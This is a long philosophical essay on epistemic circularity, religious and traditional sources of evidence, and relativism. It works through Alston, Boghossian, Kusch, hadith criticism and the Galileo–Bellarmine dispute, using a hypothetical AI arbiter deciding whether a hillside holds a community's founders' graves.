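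Roxanne is again the awkward case, because neither she nor anyone else doubts the gauge. Bergmann could answer that she ought to doubt a gauge she has never tested. But as Titelbaum notes, a reliabilist could hardly accept this, since the point of reliabilism is that a person can use a source without first having evidence that it is reliable.

*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* draws the line elsewhere. Using a crystal ball to confirm itself is foolish, and believing a witness is reliable just because the witness claims to be is dogmatic. But when a witness has given extensive testimony, a critical listener can use it to judge the witness's reliability, because a long account can contradict itself. Alvin Goldman similarly suggests that if our eyes erred at random, they would give us many inconsistent beliefs and we would notice. In that respect, checking the senses by the senses is not a no-lose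 investigation, although errors that were consistent with one another would still go undetected.

### When a challenge puts a source in doubt

If Bergmann is right, much depends on whether the community's objection puts the AI's standards in doubt, as some objections clearly would. Suppose an elder points out that the soil on the slope is acidic and may have dissolved the bones. By the AI's own standards, this is a reason to doubt that the empty trenches mean there were no graves. The operators could not remove the doubt by citing other acidic slopes where surveyors found empty trenches and concluded that there were no graves. They would need an independent check, such as trenches in similar soil where written records confirm burials of the same age.

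The case of an elder who has no complaint about the soil and simply relies on scripture is less clear. Lynch and Silva discuss an extreme version of this case. Susan trusts her senses in the usual way. Sally has the same experiences but believes each time that she is in a simulation and that what she seems to see is not there. She gets by because she always acts as if it were there. The two look at a lake, discover how differently they form beliefs, and realise that at least one of their methods is unreliable. Susan puts together a track record for her senses, but then sees that Sally could do the same for her own method just as easily.

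Lynch and Silva doubt that Susan is obliged to suspend judgment about her senses. Sally can't offer her anything that counts as a reason by Susan's principles. Susan could also have worked out before meeting Sally that her senses must be unreliable if some method with opposite results is reliable. If that possibility alone required her to suspend judgment, so would every sceptical story about dreams or demons.

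But Lynch and Silva also think that nobody could blame Susan if she did lose confidence, which is a problem for Alston. If the circular argument still works during the disagreement, Susan can justifiably, and so blamelessly, believe that she has good support for trusting her senses. She would then be blameless both in believing that she has this support and in refusing to believe what it supports. Lynch and Silva consider that combination a kind of hypocrisy, and they think hypocrisy is always open to blame. So one of the assumptions must be false, and it may be the claim that circular arguments can justify their conclusions. They don't say they have refuted that claim, only that keeping it means giving up more than Alston thought.

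An arbiter has a further reason to treat the challenge as a doubt. McBride discusses the philosopher Martin Davies's distinction between deciding what to believe and settling a question. To settle a question, a person has to treat it as open and suppose that the answer may well be no. They then can't use some otherwise good evidence, because it counts as evidence only if the answer is yes. A surveyor who is deciding what to believe about the slope can rely on trenches and induction. But if the council asks the AI to settle whether its standards are the right ones for this slope, the AI has to proceed as if they were in doubt, however confident it is. The council could ask only about the graves, but then nobody would have answered the community's challenge to the standards.

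### Having a justification and moving a doubter

A circular argument may fail to persuade a doubter even if it gives its user justification. In *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation*, Goldman holds that a speaker with a justified argument cannot always pass that justification on to a hearer.

Alston holds that a circular argument can't rationally move people who don't accept its conclusion even in practice, because they would reject its premises too. It can move people who already rely on a source in practice but have never considered whether to trust it. Members of the community look before they cross the street, so the track-record argument could rationally lead them from trusting their eyes in practice to accepting openly that eyesight is reliable. But even in practice, they don't let trenches and induction settle where the founders are, so the argument can't rationally move them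 on that question.

The operators will do worse the longer the elder keeps asking. To show that they are justified in trusting perception, they have to cite particular things that people have seen. If the elder asks what justifies those beliefs, they have to cite a principle about when seeing justifies believing. In Alston's view, part of what such a principle asserts is that perception is reliable, so the operators end up using as a premise what they set out to show, and the epistemic circle becomes a logical one. Alston compares this to tying things down with rope. We can tie down any particular belief as securely as we like, but we can't also tie down the rope, and the rope that holds that rope, and so on.

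Alston concludes that complete reflective justification is impossible for any belief, and that this is no reason to become a sceptic. Lynch and Silva agree that it is no reason for scepticism but are more troubled by the practical result. If people can support their basic principles only with circular arguments, they can't defend those principles to someone who challenges them. People who have to make decisions together have good reason to want to be able to defend their principles to each other.

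### Benchmark scores as a defence of an AI

Suppose the operators defend their AI with a benchmark of 1,000 questions about whether various sites contained graves. Their defence is as follows.

1. The AI's answers matched the answer key on 940 of the 1,000 questions.
2. The answer key is correct.
3. The hillside is similar to the sites in the benchmark.
4. So the AI's finding about the hillside is probably correct.
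5. So the AI's standards are good standards for questions of this kind.

The elder can accept premise 1, since anyone can compare two lists and count the matches. Premise 2 relies on the disputed standard, as the answer key to TruthfulQA did. Archaeologists compiled the key in this case from excavation reports, and they followed the excavation evidence wherever it conflicted with a recitation. Premise 3 is an inductive claim about which differences between sites matter. An elder who thinks the founders' resting place is unlike any other will reject it, and the operators can defend it only by citing more sites.

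The benchmark is still a real test of the AI. The AI answered from radar data and written records, without seeing the trenches, so the excavations were an independent check on its answers. It could have done worse and matched the key only 400 times. The score gives a council that already trusts archaeologists good reason to expect that the AI's answers will usually agree with what archaeologists would find.

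Step 5 is different because neither a low score nor a high one would have counted against the standard behind the key. If the AI had scored 400, its developers would have blamed the AI, and if it had scored 1,000, they would have taken credit. As a test of that standard, the benchmark is a no-lose investigation in Titelbaum's sense. Similarly, if the keepers of memory set their apprentices an exam on the recitation, the council would not treat a score of 98% as evidence about where the founders are buried.

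Excavations can surprise archaeologists in a way that a recitation cannot surprise the person who set the exam. A body sometimes turns up where every expert expected bare earth. The archaeologists' methods could therefore be shown to be wrong, which makes testing them worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile to check a long testimony that might contain errors. But such a surprise will impress the elder only as far as the elder accepts what is found in a trench as evidence about the founders.

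The defence is weaker if another model does the marking, as it might for an essay assessing a whole site. If that model learned from similar texts and graders, it will tend to share the first model's mistakes and mark them as correct. Even premise 1 then depends on the kind of judgment in question, and the operators are in nearly the same position as Roxanne.

They might add that five different models all found no graves. The weight of that agreement depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model reports "no graves" for 90% of slopes without graves and 30% of slopes with them. Starting from even odds, one such report raises the probability that the slope is empty to 75%. Five reports would raise it above 99% if the models' errors were independent, but only to 75% if the models always erred together. Models trained on overlapping text with similar grading are likely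 to be much closer to erring together than to erring independently.

Even if the errors were independent, that would not help the operators make their case to the elder. They would need to know which slopes really have graves to estimate the 90% and the 30%, and they would take that from the archaeologists' answer key.

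## Revelation and tradition as sources of evidence

If Alston is right, neither the surveyors nor the elders can defend their most basic sources of belief without circularity. But scripture and recitation may not be basic sources for the community, depending on why its members trust them. Those reasons also affect how much of the dispute the two sides could settle using shared standards.

### Derived and basic trust

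Suppose an elder says that many witnesses saw the founders heal the sick, that the witnesses had nothing to gain by lying, and that scribes copied their accounts with care. She is treating scripture as derived evidence, trusting it because other evidence suggests it is reliable. She relies on observation, testimony and induction, all of which the AI accepts. The AI may find her reasons weak, but it can assess them, and the two can argue about particular points such as the age of the oldest manuscript.

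Another elder might trust scripture the way she trusts her eyes. Reading the passage about the burial gives her a reason to believe it, and she doesn't think this reason depends on what anyone has learned about witnesses or scribes. Trusting revelation is then one of her basic norms. Scripture can still mislead her, perhaps because she misreads a verse, just as her eyes can mislead her in fog.

Philosophers who share common ground have argued about derived trust for centuries. John Locke held in 1690 that whatever God has revealed is certainly true, but that reason must judge whether God revealed it. David Hume replied in effect, in his 1748 essay on miracles, that reason will almost never show that God did. He argued that uniform experience supports the laws of nature, so people should accept testimony of a miracle only if it would be even more surprising for the witnesses to be wrong. Richard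 Price objected in 1767 that people rightly believe a newspaper's report of a lottery result, however long the odds against those numbers. All three were arguing about how much testimony can support, and an AI with empiricist standards could take part in that argument.

Suppose the surveyors dig at twenty other places where the scripture locates a tomb, and find nothing at any of them. By her own norms, the first elder should now trust the scripture less. If she refuses, she is making a mistake that she could in principle recognise. The second elder, whose trust is basic, also accepts that the trenches were empty and that this is some evidence against the scripture. But she gives the scripture weight that doesn't depend on its record, so she may conclude that digging is a poor way to identify holy ground. She and the AI could agree about every trench and every manuscript and still disagree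 about the founders, because her basic norms, unlike the first elder's, conflict with the AI's.

Many believers probably combine the two kinds of trust. A member may grow up trusting scripture without argument and learn the arguments about manuscripts later. One way to find out whether her belief depends on those arguments is to ask if she would stop believing if they failed. In *Precis of Perceiving God*, Alston (1994) sorts the grounds of religious belief, including various kinds of revelation, into direct experience of God and inference to the best explanation. He thinks the two can support each other, since one may supply background beliefs that the other needs or remove doubts about it.

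### How hadith scholars grade transmitters

A tradition can have its own strict tests. Hadith are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did, and Muslim scholars have spent more than a thousand years separating sound reports from mistaken and forged ones. A hadith comes with a chain of transmitters, each naming the person they heard it from. Ibn al-Salah, a thirteenth-century scholar, set out what became the standard definition of a sound report. Under his definition, the chain must have no gaps, and every transmitter must be honest and accurate. The report must not conflict with better-attested ones or have a hidden defect, such as a link that only looks continuous.

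The jurist Malik passed on reports he had heard from Nafi, who had heard them from Ibn Umar, one of the Prophet's Companions. According to biographical dictionaries, Ibn Umar died in about 693, Malik was born in about 711, and Nafi died in about 735. Nafi had been Ibn Umar's slave and therefore knew him well, and Malik was old enough to study with Nafi. If another version of one of these reports has Malik quoting Ibn Umar directly, a critic can tell that a link is missing, because Ibn Umar died before Malik was born.

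Critics tested accuracy by comparison. Ibn Hibban, writing in the tenth century, says that the critic Yahya ibn Ma'in collected Hammad ibn Salama's reports from some seventeen of Hammad's students. Ibn Ma'in explained that he needed so many copies to tell Hammad's mistakes apart from the students' mistakes. He attributed an error to Hammad if all the students shared it, and to a single student if that student differed from the rest. In the fifteenth century, Ibn Hajar sorted thousands of transmitters into twelve grades, with the Companions at the top and known forgers at the bottom.

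Historians would recognise most of the methods of hadith criticism. They also ask whether a witness was in a position to know, whether the dates fit and whether two accounts are independent, and editors of ancient texts trace shared errors to work out which manuscripts descend from which. Unlike historians, Sunni critics treat all the Companions as honest and cite the Qur'an in support, so their trust in the first link of the chain rests partly on revelation. Shia critics judge the Companions one by one. The historian Joseph Schacht argued in 1950 that later scholars had often extended chains backwards to more prestigious names, in which case even a perfect chain may have been forged by someone who knew the rules. Harald Motzki and others answered him by checking whether variations in the wording follow the branches of the chains, and they traced some reports to the first Islamic century.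 Both Schacht and Motzki argued from texts that anyone can examine.

The council could likewise ask the keepers of memory for names, dates, overlapping lifetimes and, above all, a second line of recitation. If there have been eleven handovers, each with a 95% chance of passing on the burial place correctly, the chance that the whole line did so is 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. At 99% per handover, it is about 90%.

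Suppose two lines separated at the start, each is 57% likely to be right, and both name this slope out of 21 that were equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other slopes, they are about 97% likely to be right, because two wrong lines would seldom name the same slope. If the lines separated only at the last handover, the probability stays at about 60%. These figures assume that the first keeper knew the truth, and the trenches would still count against the result. But the AI can do the whole calculation without accepting Tradition as a basic norm.

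### Alston's parity argument

Elders whose trust is basic need a different defence, and the best-known one is in Alston's *Perceiving God* (1991). The book is about people who take themselves to be directly aware of God, whether in a dramatic vision or in a quiet sense of presence that lasts for much of the day. Based on these experiences, they believe that God is guiding them or giving them a message, or that God is good or loving. Alston compares the way they form these beliefs with the way everyone forms beliefs about tables and trees.

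1. People form and check beliefs through what Alston calls doxastic practices, such as relying on sense perception, on memory or on reasoning. Forming beliefs about God from apparent experiences of God is another such practice.
2. Nobody can show that a basic practice is reliable without epistemic circularity.
3. The lack of a non-circular defence is therefore no reason to rank experience of God below sense perception.
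4. It is rational to engage in a socially established practice unless there is sufficient reason to think it unreliable.
5. The Christian practice of forming beliefs about God from experience is socially established, and nobody has given sufficient reason to think it unreliable.
6. So it is rational for Christians who engage in this practice to continue.
7. Engaging in a practice commits a person to regarding it as reliable. So it is also rational for them to regard it as reliable and, if nothing else is missing, as a source of justified beliefs.

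Step 2 extends Alston's point about track records. He examines many other arguments that the senses are reliable, including the argument that their reliability best explains our experiences, and concludes that each one either is circular or fails for another reason. Anyone who rejects religious experience because it lacks a non-circular proof, but trusts the senses without one, applies a double standard.

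Step 4 is partly practical. If people have no non-circular way to tell reliable basic practices from unreliable ones, it would be foolish to give up the ones they have, even if they could. Alston adds that some practices support themselves in a significant way. In his view, the senses do this through their practical success, and the Christian practice does it by giving believers the insight they need for spiritual growth. This support is circular, but a practice could easily have lacked it.

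Step 5 depends on the practice having its own checks. If someone reports that God has told them to despise their neighbours, other Christians will compare the message with established doctrine and look at how it affects the person's life. A report that fails such tests loses its initial justification, much as a traveller's report of a lake in the desert does when the traveller learns about mirages.

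Alston holds that a belief is justified only if it has a ground that reliably indicates its truth. He claims to show that it is rational for believers to take experience of God to be such a ground, but not that it is one. The philosopher Norman Kretzmann objected that this leaves the beliefs themselves without proper support. In *Reply to Critics*, Alston (1995) answers with his regress argument, according to which a belief can be justified even if nobody is justified in thinking that its source is reliable.

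That answer defends the believer but offers little to anyone else. *Practical and Epistemic Justification* points out that to convince us such a belief is justified, Alston has to convince us that a reliable process caused it, and that if his argument established this, it would also establish that God exists. An outsider can accept all seven steps and still conclude only that the believer is being reasonable. Alston also grants that experience of God justifies beliefs less strongly than sensory experience does.

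Applying the argument to the hillside takes some work, because people don't usually claim to learn where a body lies by perceiving God. Alston allows that someone may hear God speaking to them as they read the Bible, so a member who has had that experience with the burial passage could use the argument unchanged. Members who simply trust the text or the keepers would have to argue that this trust is an established practice with its own checks, which seems plausible.

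The empty trenches are a bigger problem. Alston thinks that conflicts between science and religion can only be peripheral, because science studies how the natural world works while religion is concerned with ultimate reality and how people should relate to it. Whether there are bones in a slope is a question about the natural world, so by Alston's own division, the community's claim about the graves is for the surveyors to assess.

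### Plantinga's agreement and his doubts

Alvin Plantinga, another leading Christian philosopher, accepts step 2. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), he writes that Alston has shown this for sense perception, or has come as near to it "as philosophers ever get to establishing any important conclusion". He says that, on Alston's view, the senses and the Christian practice are "in the same leaky epistemological boat".

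Alston sets out his doubts about step 4 before replying to them. What it is rational for a person to do depends on their goals and on their beliefs about how to reach them. Here the goal is to believe truths and avoid errors. If we count the person's belief that the practice is reliable, it is obviously rational for them to engage in it, and the argument is trivial. If we leave that belief out, they have no reason to expect the practice to lead to the truth, and engaging in it no longer looks rational.

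Alston replies that he had in mind a normal, reasonably intelligent person who does believe that the usual practices are reliable, but realises that they can't show this and so shouldn't rely on that belief when deciding what to do. Such a person can still compare keeping their practices with replacing them. As far as they can tell, the replacements would be no better, so switching would be irrational. This answers the charge of triviality, but the argument then gives only a reason against changing practices, which is much weaker than a reason to think that one's present practice leads to the truth.

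Plantinga's questions also led Alston to the more damaging admission that nobody can assess every practice without already relying on some. The argument was meant to assess all practices from outside, but we have to look, listen, remember and infer to find out which ones a society has established. It is also arbitrary, as Thomas Reid complained, to trust reason without proof while demanding proof from the senses. Alston therefore says he is inclined to "ditch" the appeal to practical rationality. He proposes instead that people start with whatever ways of forming beliefs they find themselves firmly committed to, remove contradictions as they go, and in extreme cases give up a practice to keep the whole as coherent as possible.

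The new version fits the hillside case better because the community is committed to sight, induction and scripture all at once. If surveys kept contradicting the scripture about places and dates, its members would have to restore coherence, perhaps by reading the burial passage as a symbol. Alston's proposal doesn't specify which commitment they should revise.

Plantinga argues that if God exists, God has probably given people a way of knowing it that works when their minds function properly, so a critic can't show that Christian belief is unreasonable without first showing that it is false. An arbiter who accepted this would have to settle a theological question before deciding what counts as evidence about the graves.

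### Rival religions, missing checks and entrenched habits

Alston regards the conflict among religions as the most serious difficulty for his view. Christians, Muslims and Hindus check their experiences against different background beliefs, so he has to treat each religion as having its own practice, and these practices contradict one another. Even in the worst case, where nobody has an independent reason to think one practice is more reliable than the rest, he thinks it rational for people to stay with their own, in the hope that someone will eventually sort out the contradictions.

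*Perceiving God* supports this with an analogy. Most of us see the world as a collection of separate objects. Alston imagines a second culture that sees it as a continuous medium, thicker in some places than in others, and a third that sees a flow of brief events. All three groups cope equally well. If we met these people and found no neutral way to decide who was right, it would hardly be irrational for us to go on seeing objects.

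Perhaps not, but we might well become less confident, and the same problem arises within Alston's argument. If five established religious practices contradict one another about what God wants, at most one of them can be reliable on that subject. A believer with no independent reason to favour any of them should apparently give their own no more than a one in five chance of being reliable, and it is hard to see how they could then regard it as reliable, as step 7 requires. They could reply that their own practice gives them reasons to prefer it and that, according to step 2, nobody ever has anything better, but members of the other four religions can reply in the same way. This problem doesn't arise for the senses, because people everywhere use much the same ones and their rivals exist only in Alston's thought experiment.

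A second objection is that reports of experiences of God can't be checked the way sensory claims can. If someone claims to see a heron on the pond, others with good eyes can look from the same spot in good light, and if they see no heron, that counts against the claim. Many people also never have experiences of God. Alston answers that few people practise theoretical physics either, and that a practice isn't unreliable just because few people take part in it. He adds that sensory claims can be tested this way because physical things behave regularly, whereas God, as believers describe God, does not appear on demand. He calls insisting on the same test "epistemic imperialism", because it judges one practice by the rules of another.

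In *Religious Disagreements and Doxastic Practices*, Adams (1994) partly supports him, agreeing that people can be rational only through practices they learn from others and that no single criterion, such as inference to the best explanation, can replace all these practices. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that every source of belief must pass the same tests.

Even so, Alston's answer only removes an objection. It explains why checks would be missing if experience of God were reliable, but they would also be missing if it were not. The answer also doesn't apply to the graves, because buried bodies do behave regularly. They decay at rates that depend on the soil, and burying them disturbs the ground.

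Critics also worry that the argument would protect any practice that has lasted long enough. Alston first replies that a practice can lose this protection by contradicting itself too often or by clashing with other practices. Some contradiction is tolerable, since witnesses to a car accident also contradict one another. Astrology is as well established as many religions, but its forecasts can be checked. Under this defence, though, a practice that never makes checkable claims is the hardest to disqualify.

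Alston's second defence of a practice is that it is socially established. In the book, he contrasts long-lived practices with that of an imaginary man, Cedric, who consults sun-dried tomatoes. He suggests that a practice that has lasted for generations would probably not have survived unless it put people in touch with some part of reality. But doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years, and a practice can also survive because it comforts people or holds a group together. If the real reason to keep a practice is that the alternatives are no better, Cedric could give the same reason for keeping his, and it is unclear why it should matter how many others share a practice.

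### What people count as a good reason

All this would matter less if people's norms hardly differed in practice. Psychologists and philosophers have tested the claim that these norms differ broadly between cultures and found little support for it.

In 2001, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported asking students at Rutgers University about a man called Bob. His friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob believes that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob's belief is justified but true only by luck, and most philosophers deny that he knows. They call such stories Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier. Most of the East Asian students said that Bob really knows, while most of the Western students said that he only believes. Some philosophers concluded that intuitions about knowledge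 depend on upbringing.

The East Asian group had 23 people. In *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, Kim and Yuan repeated the test at Yale with the same wording. Of 82 East Asian students, 85.4% denied that Bob knows, compared with 86.2% of 58 Caucasian students. Two earlier attempts had also failed to find the difference.

Later studies recruited people well beyond American campuses. Machery, Stich and colleagues, in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, analysed answers from 2,230 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages, to a story about a man who believes, correctly but by luck, that his wife is in hospital. At 15 sites, people were significantly more likely than French participants to deny that the man knew, and the odds of a denial were about 4.5 times as high in Brazil as in France. The newer *Registered Replication Report* tested 4,724 people in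 19 regions with three stories. Participants were 1.86 times as likely to attribute knowledge in an ordinary case as in a matching Gettier case. People in very different places therefore seem to distinguish knowing something from being right by luck, though not equally sharply. But none of these stories involves a scripture or a keeper of memory, so people who agree about them could still disagree about cases that do.

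Studies of religious belief find differences in epistemic norms. Metz, Weisberg and Weisberg (2018), in *Non‐Scientific Criteria for Belief Sustain Counter‐Scientific Beliefs*, asked Americans what makes a belief legitimate, using interviews, two online surveys and a nationally representative phone poll. People who accept evolution stressed empirical evidence and scientific consensus. Creationists also stressed the Bible, religious authority and what they know in their hearts. These criteria predicted views on evolution even after the researchers controlled for religion, politics and education.

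The same person may also use different criteria for different subjects. Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo (2023), in *Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science*, ran three studies with 707 American participants. In the first, people rated 19 reasons for accepting a claim on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). For religious claims, religious reasons such as "It's in Scripture" scored 0.64 points higher than they did for scientific claims, and scientific reasons scored 0.44 points lower. Whether a claim explains things well mattered about equally for both kinds of claim.

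Other participants guessed how a priest and a scientist would rate the reasons. They expected the two to differ by 2.29 points on religious reasons, more than three times the difference in people's own ratings. Nobody asked real priests or scientists, so the guesses may be accurate. But they suggest that ordinary people apply these norms less strictly than they think priests and scientists do.

The second study compared religious and scientific beliefs that each participant held about equally firmly, such as that there is life after death and that continents move. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their religious beliefs 1.41 points more important to them and 0.56 points less open to revision. In the third study, people who rejected the scientific consensus on subjects such as vaccines or climate change gave religious reasons more often than those who accepted it, but only 41 participants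 had chosen such a belief, so that comparison is less secure. People who believed there is no God relied less on religious reasons and intuition than believers did, which suggests that the subject of a belief doesn't determine the norms people apply to it.

Believers also seem to expect less explanation in religion. In *Science Demands Explanation, Religion Tolerates Mystery*, Liquin, Metz and Lombrozo had 208 people rate 70 "why" questions from a public website on seven-point scales. Participants rated questions about science 1.39 points higher than questions about religion on how much they demanded an explanation. They rated "It's a mystery" 1.81 points higher as an answer to religious questions than to scientific ones. The gaps were smaller among more religious participants, but they remained in later studies that accounted for how firmly people held the relevant beliefs.

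McPhetres and Zuckerman (2017), in *Religious People Endorse Different Standards of Evidence*, measured standards of evidence more directly by telling 702 participants about an effect and asking how many more times it would have to occur before they could be certain of it. When the effect was attributed to prayer, religious people asked for fewer repetitions than nonreligious people did. *Religiosity Predicts Evidentiary Standards* reports a preregistered replication in which religious participants again favoured religious claims over scientific ones, while nonreligious participants treated both alike.

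Most of these participants were American, and the religious ones were mostly Christian. We also can't tell from the results whether anyone's trust in scripture is basic. A person who rates "It's in Scripture" as an excellent reason may trust the text because they think it comes from good witnesses, or may trust it without relying on witnesses at all. The low openness to revision is some evidence of basic trust, but people also hold on to beliefs that matter to them for other reasons.

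In further experiments that Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo describe, people saw a person who looked for more evidence for a scientific claim as more committed to science, and a person who declined to look for more evidence for a religious claim as more committed to religion. Other members might therefore see an elder who agreed to have the recitation tested as less faithful, whatever the test showed.

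## The argument from circularity to relativism

Some believers seem to hold different norms from the AI's, and neither side can defend its most basic norms without circularity. Epistemic relativists conclude that beliefs are justified only relative to an epistemic system, and that no system is correct absolutely. Their view is about justification, so a relativist can still hold that the founders' bodies are either in the slope or not.

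### Galileo and Bellarmine

In 1610 Galileo announced his telescope observations, including moons around Jupiter. He soon found that Venus goes through a full cycle of phases, as our Moon does. He thought such observations supported Copernicus, who held that the Earth moves around the Sun. But the Bible describes the Sun as moving. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the most important theologian in Rome, accepted that astronomers could use Copernicus's system in their calculations, but he did not want them to present it as literally true. In March 1616 the Church suspended Copernicus's book "until corrected".

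Richard Rorty's *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979) made the dispute between Galileo and Bellarmine famous among relativists. Rorty asked what determines that scripture is not an excellent source of evidence about the heavens. He argued that neither man could have given today's usual answer, that religion and astronomy are separate subjects, because people came to separate them only later, partly as a result of Galileo's victory. Rorty concluded that Bellarmine was not being "illogical or unscientific", and he thought the dispute no different in kind from a political one, such as that between Kerensky and Lenin in 1917.

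Bellarmine did look through the telescope, contrary to a common story, repeated by Boghossian, that he refused because he had scripture. Kusch, in *Boghossian on Epistemological and Moral Relativism*, quotes a letter of April 1611 in which Bellarmine reports seeing "some very marvellous things concerning the moon and Venus" and asks the Jesuit mathematicians in Rome for their opinion. Cremonini, another of Galileo's opponents, was the one with a reputation for refusing.

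Telescope observations did not settle the matter either. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, explain that Venus's phases showed it circles the Sun, which counted against the traditional model, in which everything circles the Earth. But the phases also fit a model that the astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun and Moon circle a stationary Earth. Galileo was betting that further discoveries would decide between Brahe and Copernicus.

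Galileo did not reject revelation either. As Kusch recounts, he and Bellarmine both believed that the Bible was the word of God and could not conflict with anything reason had demonstrated. Both would reinterpret a passage that seemed to contradict a demonstrated claim about nature, and both would defer to the Bible on claims that were beyond human demonstration. They disagreed about claims that nobody had yet demonstrated but that someone might. Galileo wanted the Church to wait before committing itself on these, while Bellarmine wanted to keep the literal reading in the meantime. Bellarmine also probably thought that nobody could ever demonstrate how the heavens were arranged.

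Bellarmine wrote his *Letter on Galileo's Theories, 1615* to Paolo Foscarini, a friar who had tried to reconcile Copernicus with scripture. He said that if there were a true demonstration that the Earth circles the Sun, the Church would have to be very careful in explaining the passages that seem to contradict it, and "we would rather have to say that we did not understand them" than call a demonstrated truth false. But nobody had shown him such a demonstration. He argued that a model can predict what we see without being true, and he would not depart from the Church Fathers' reading of scripture in a case of doubt. He also appealed to the senses: someone on a ship sees the shore move away and knows that this is an illusion, but he thought we clearly experience that the Earth stands still.

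So Bellarmine is a poor example of someone no observation could persuade. In the 1820s the Church allowed books that presented the Earth's motion as fact, and Catholics now read the passages much as he said they would have to. An elder who took his position would tell the council what sort of excavation would count as a demonstration, and would reinterpret the burial passage if the surveyors carried it out and found nothing.

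### The argument in steps

Boghossian set out to refute relativism, but first constructed an argument for it from Rorty's discussion. In *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, Kusch breaks the argument into steps, which are summarized below.

1. There are rival epistemic systems, each with at least one basic norm that the other lacks or rejects.
2. People who meet a rival system and keep their own have to justify doing so.
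3. They can only do this with the norms of their own system, since they have no others.
4. A defence of a norm that relies on that same norm is worthless.
5. So nobody can have a justified belief that their own system is more correct than its rivals.
6. If some system were correct absolutely, it would be possible to have justified beliefs about which one it was.
7. So no system is correct absolutely.

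People who use the argument in conversation usually go straight from rival systems and circular defences to the conclusion. Kusch's version includes the steps they leave out. Nobody would be obliged to defend their system without step 2, and if step 6 were missing, the argument would show only that we can't tell which system is correct.

Kusch also presents step 4 as a norm within our own system. The hillside community could have a different system, one that allows its elders to defend scripture by citing scripture. Step 4 would then stop the AI's operators from defending their norms but would not stop the elders, unless the relativist claims that step 4 is correct for everyone. That would make step 4 an absolute norm, and relativists say there are no absolute norms.

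### Whether the two men had rival systems

Boghossian denies that Bellarmine is an example of step 1. Bellarmine read the Bible with his eyes, expected it to contain the same words the next day and deduced consequences from it. He could also see that the Moon was half full. If Revelation was a basic norm for him and overrode Observation about the heavens, he needed a reason for treating the heavens differently, and Boghossian thinks he had none. A system that makes arbitrary distinctions is incoherent, so we need not take it seriously as a rival. Boghossian finds it more charitable to suppose that Bellarmine thought he had ordinary evidence that the Bible was the word of God. Bellarmine and Galileo would then have shared all their basic norms.

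MacFarlane replies that this argument would rule out Induction as a basic norm too, because what we infer from past cases sometimes conflicts with what we see. Basic norms can conflict as long as the system gives a consistent verdict once everything is weighed. Kusch adds that Bellarmine had reasons for treating the heavens differently, and that they were not arbitrary, though we would not accept them now. The standard physics of his day held that different laws governed the heavens and the region below the Moon. Also, nobody could see the Earth move, whereas anyone could see a half moon.

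Vanrie and Van Dyck agree with Boghossian that Galileo and Bellarmine shared their basic norms, including one that told them to believe what an inspired reading of the Bible entails. But they don't think this defeats the relativist's argument. The two men even agreed, in the abstract, on how to settle conflicts between norms. Observation and reasoning took priority on matters that could be demonstrated, and scripture on matters of faith. They disagreed about which rule covered the motion of the Earth, and their shared tradition had no answer because nobody had faced observations like Galileo's before. Galileo accused his opponents of begging the question, and Bellarmine could have said the same of him. Vanrie and Van Dyck conclude that both ways of extending the tradition were equally rational. But they do not accept every response as rational, since it would have been irrational to ignore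 the telescope altogether.

That is a fair verdict on what the two men had reason to believe in 1615, but it doesn't show that their approaches were equally good ways of finding out how the heavens are arranged. Vanrie and Van Dyck would answer that the success of later astronomy impresses us only because we have already adopted Galileo's approach. But Bellarmine also thought that a demonstration should change how people read the Bible, so later astronomers could have made at least part of their case to him in his own terms.

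The community in the hillside case does have a rival system, because Revelation and Tradition are basic for it. Boghossian's demand for a reason still has some force, because members would hire the surveyors to find a water main and can be asked why they don't trust them about the founders. They might answer that God hides the founders' graves from anyone who digs for them. This answer makes their system coherent, but it also means that an empty trench gives no evidence about the graves.

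### When a rival system calls for an answer

Boghossian's second reply targets steps 2 and 4. He holds that people are "blindly entitled" to use the epistemic system they find themselves with, without first showing that it is correct. They have to defend it only when they meet a rival whose achievements are "impressive enough to make us legitimately doubt the correctness of our own". Until then, a defence that relies on their own norms is acceptable. Like Michael Bergmann, who thinks circularity is harmless until a source of belief is in doubt, Boghossian thinks that whether circularity is a fault depends on the circumstances.

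The rival system must be coherent, be in actual use and have a proven track record. Kusch considers whether living religious traditions qualify by comparing his own system with that of Alston, who relied on experience of God as well as on the senses. Kusch doesn't rely on experience of God, and he sees no reason for either of them to switch. Alston already accepts the norms behind science, so he would gain no scientific achievements by adopting Kusch's system, and what Alston learned from religious experience doesn't impress Kusch enough to make him adopt Alston's.

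But Boghossian never says what would make a system impressive enough. If the test is successful prediction, few religious traditions will pass it. A believer might point instead to the lives the tradition has changed, or to its survival through centuries of persecution. Those may be real achievements, but the AI would need a reason to think they make a tradition a better guide to where people are buried. The test is not neutral, because each side will judge achievements by its own norms.

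Boghossian's exception can still apply to a tradition with a record of surprising claims that proved correct. Suppose the keepers had named the locations of ten lost settlements, and archaeologists who had expected nothing there then found all ten. The AI would have to ask, by its own standards, whether it had given recitation too little weight. Without such a record, the exception does not require the operators to suspend the AI's standards just because the community is old, sincere and thoughtful.

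But the elders can claim blind entitlement too. The sociologist David Bloor makes this objection to Boghossian, as Kusch reports. Bloor and his colleague Barry Barnes don't need step 4, because they can allow circular defences and point out that every side has one. Boghossian's reply shows why the operators may go on using induction, but not that induction is a better guide than recitation.

Kusch accuses Boghossian of confusing two kinds of doubt. Meeting Alston makes Kusch doubt that anyone could stand outside both systems and declare one absolutely correct, but not that his own system is correct by its own standards. Kusch calls this reaction "epistemic ambivalence", adapting a term the philosopher David Wong uses for moral disagreements, and considers relativism the natural response because it requires both people to change the least. But other responses also require little change. Kusch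 could think that Alston was reasonable but mistaken, or could be less sure which of them was right. Neither would make him give up the idea that one system is better than another.

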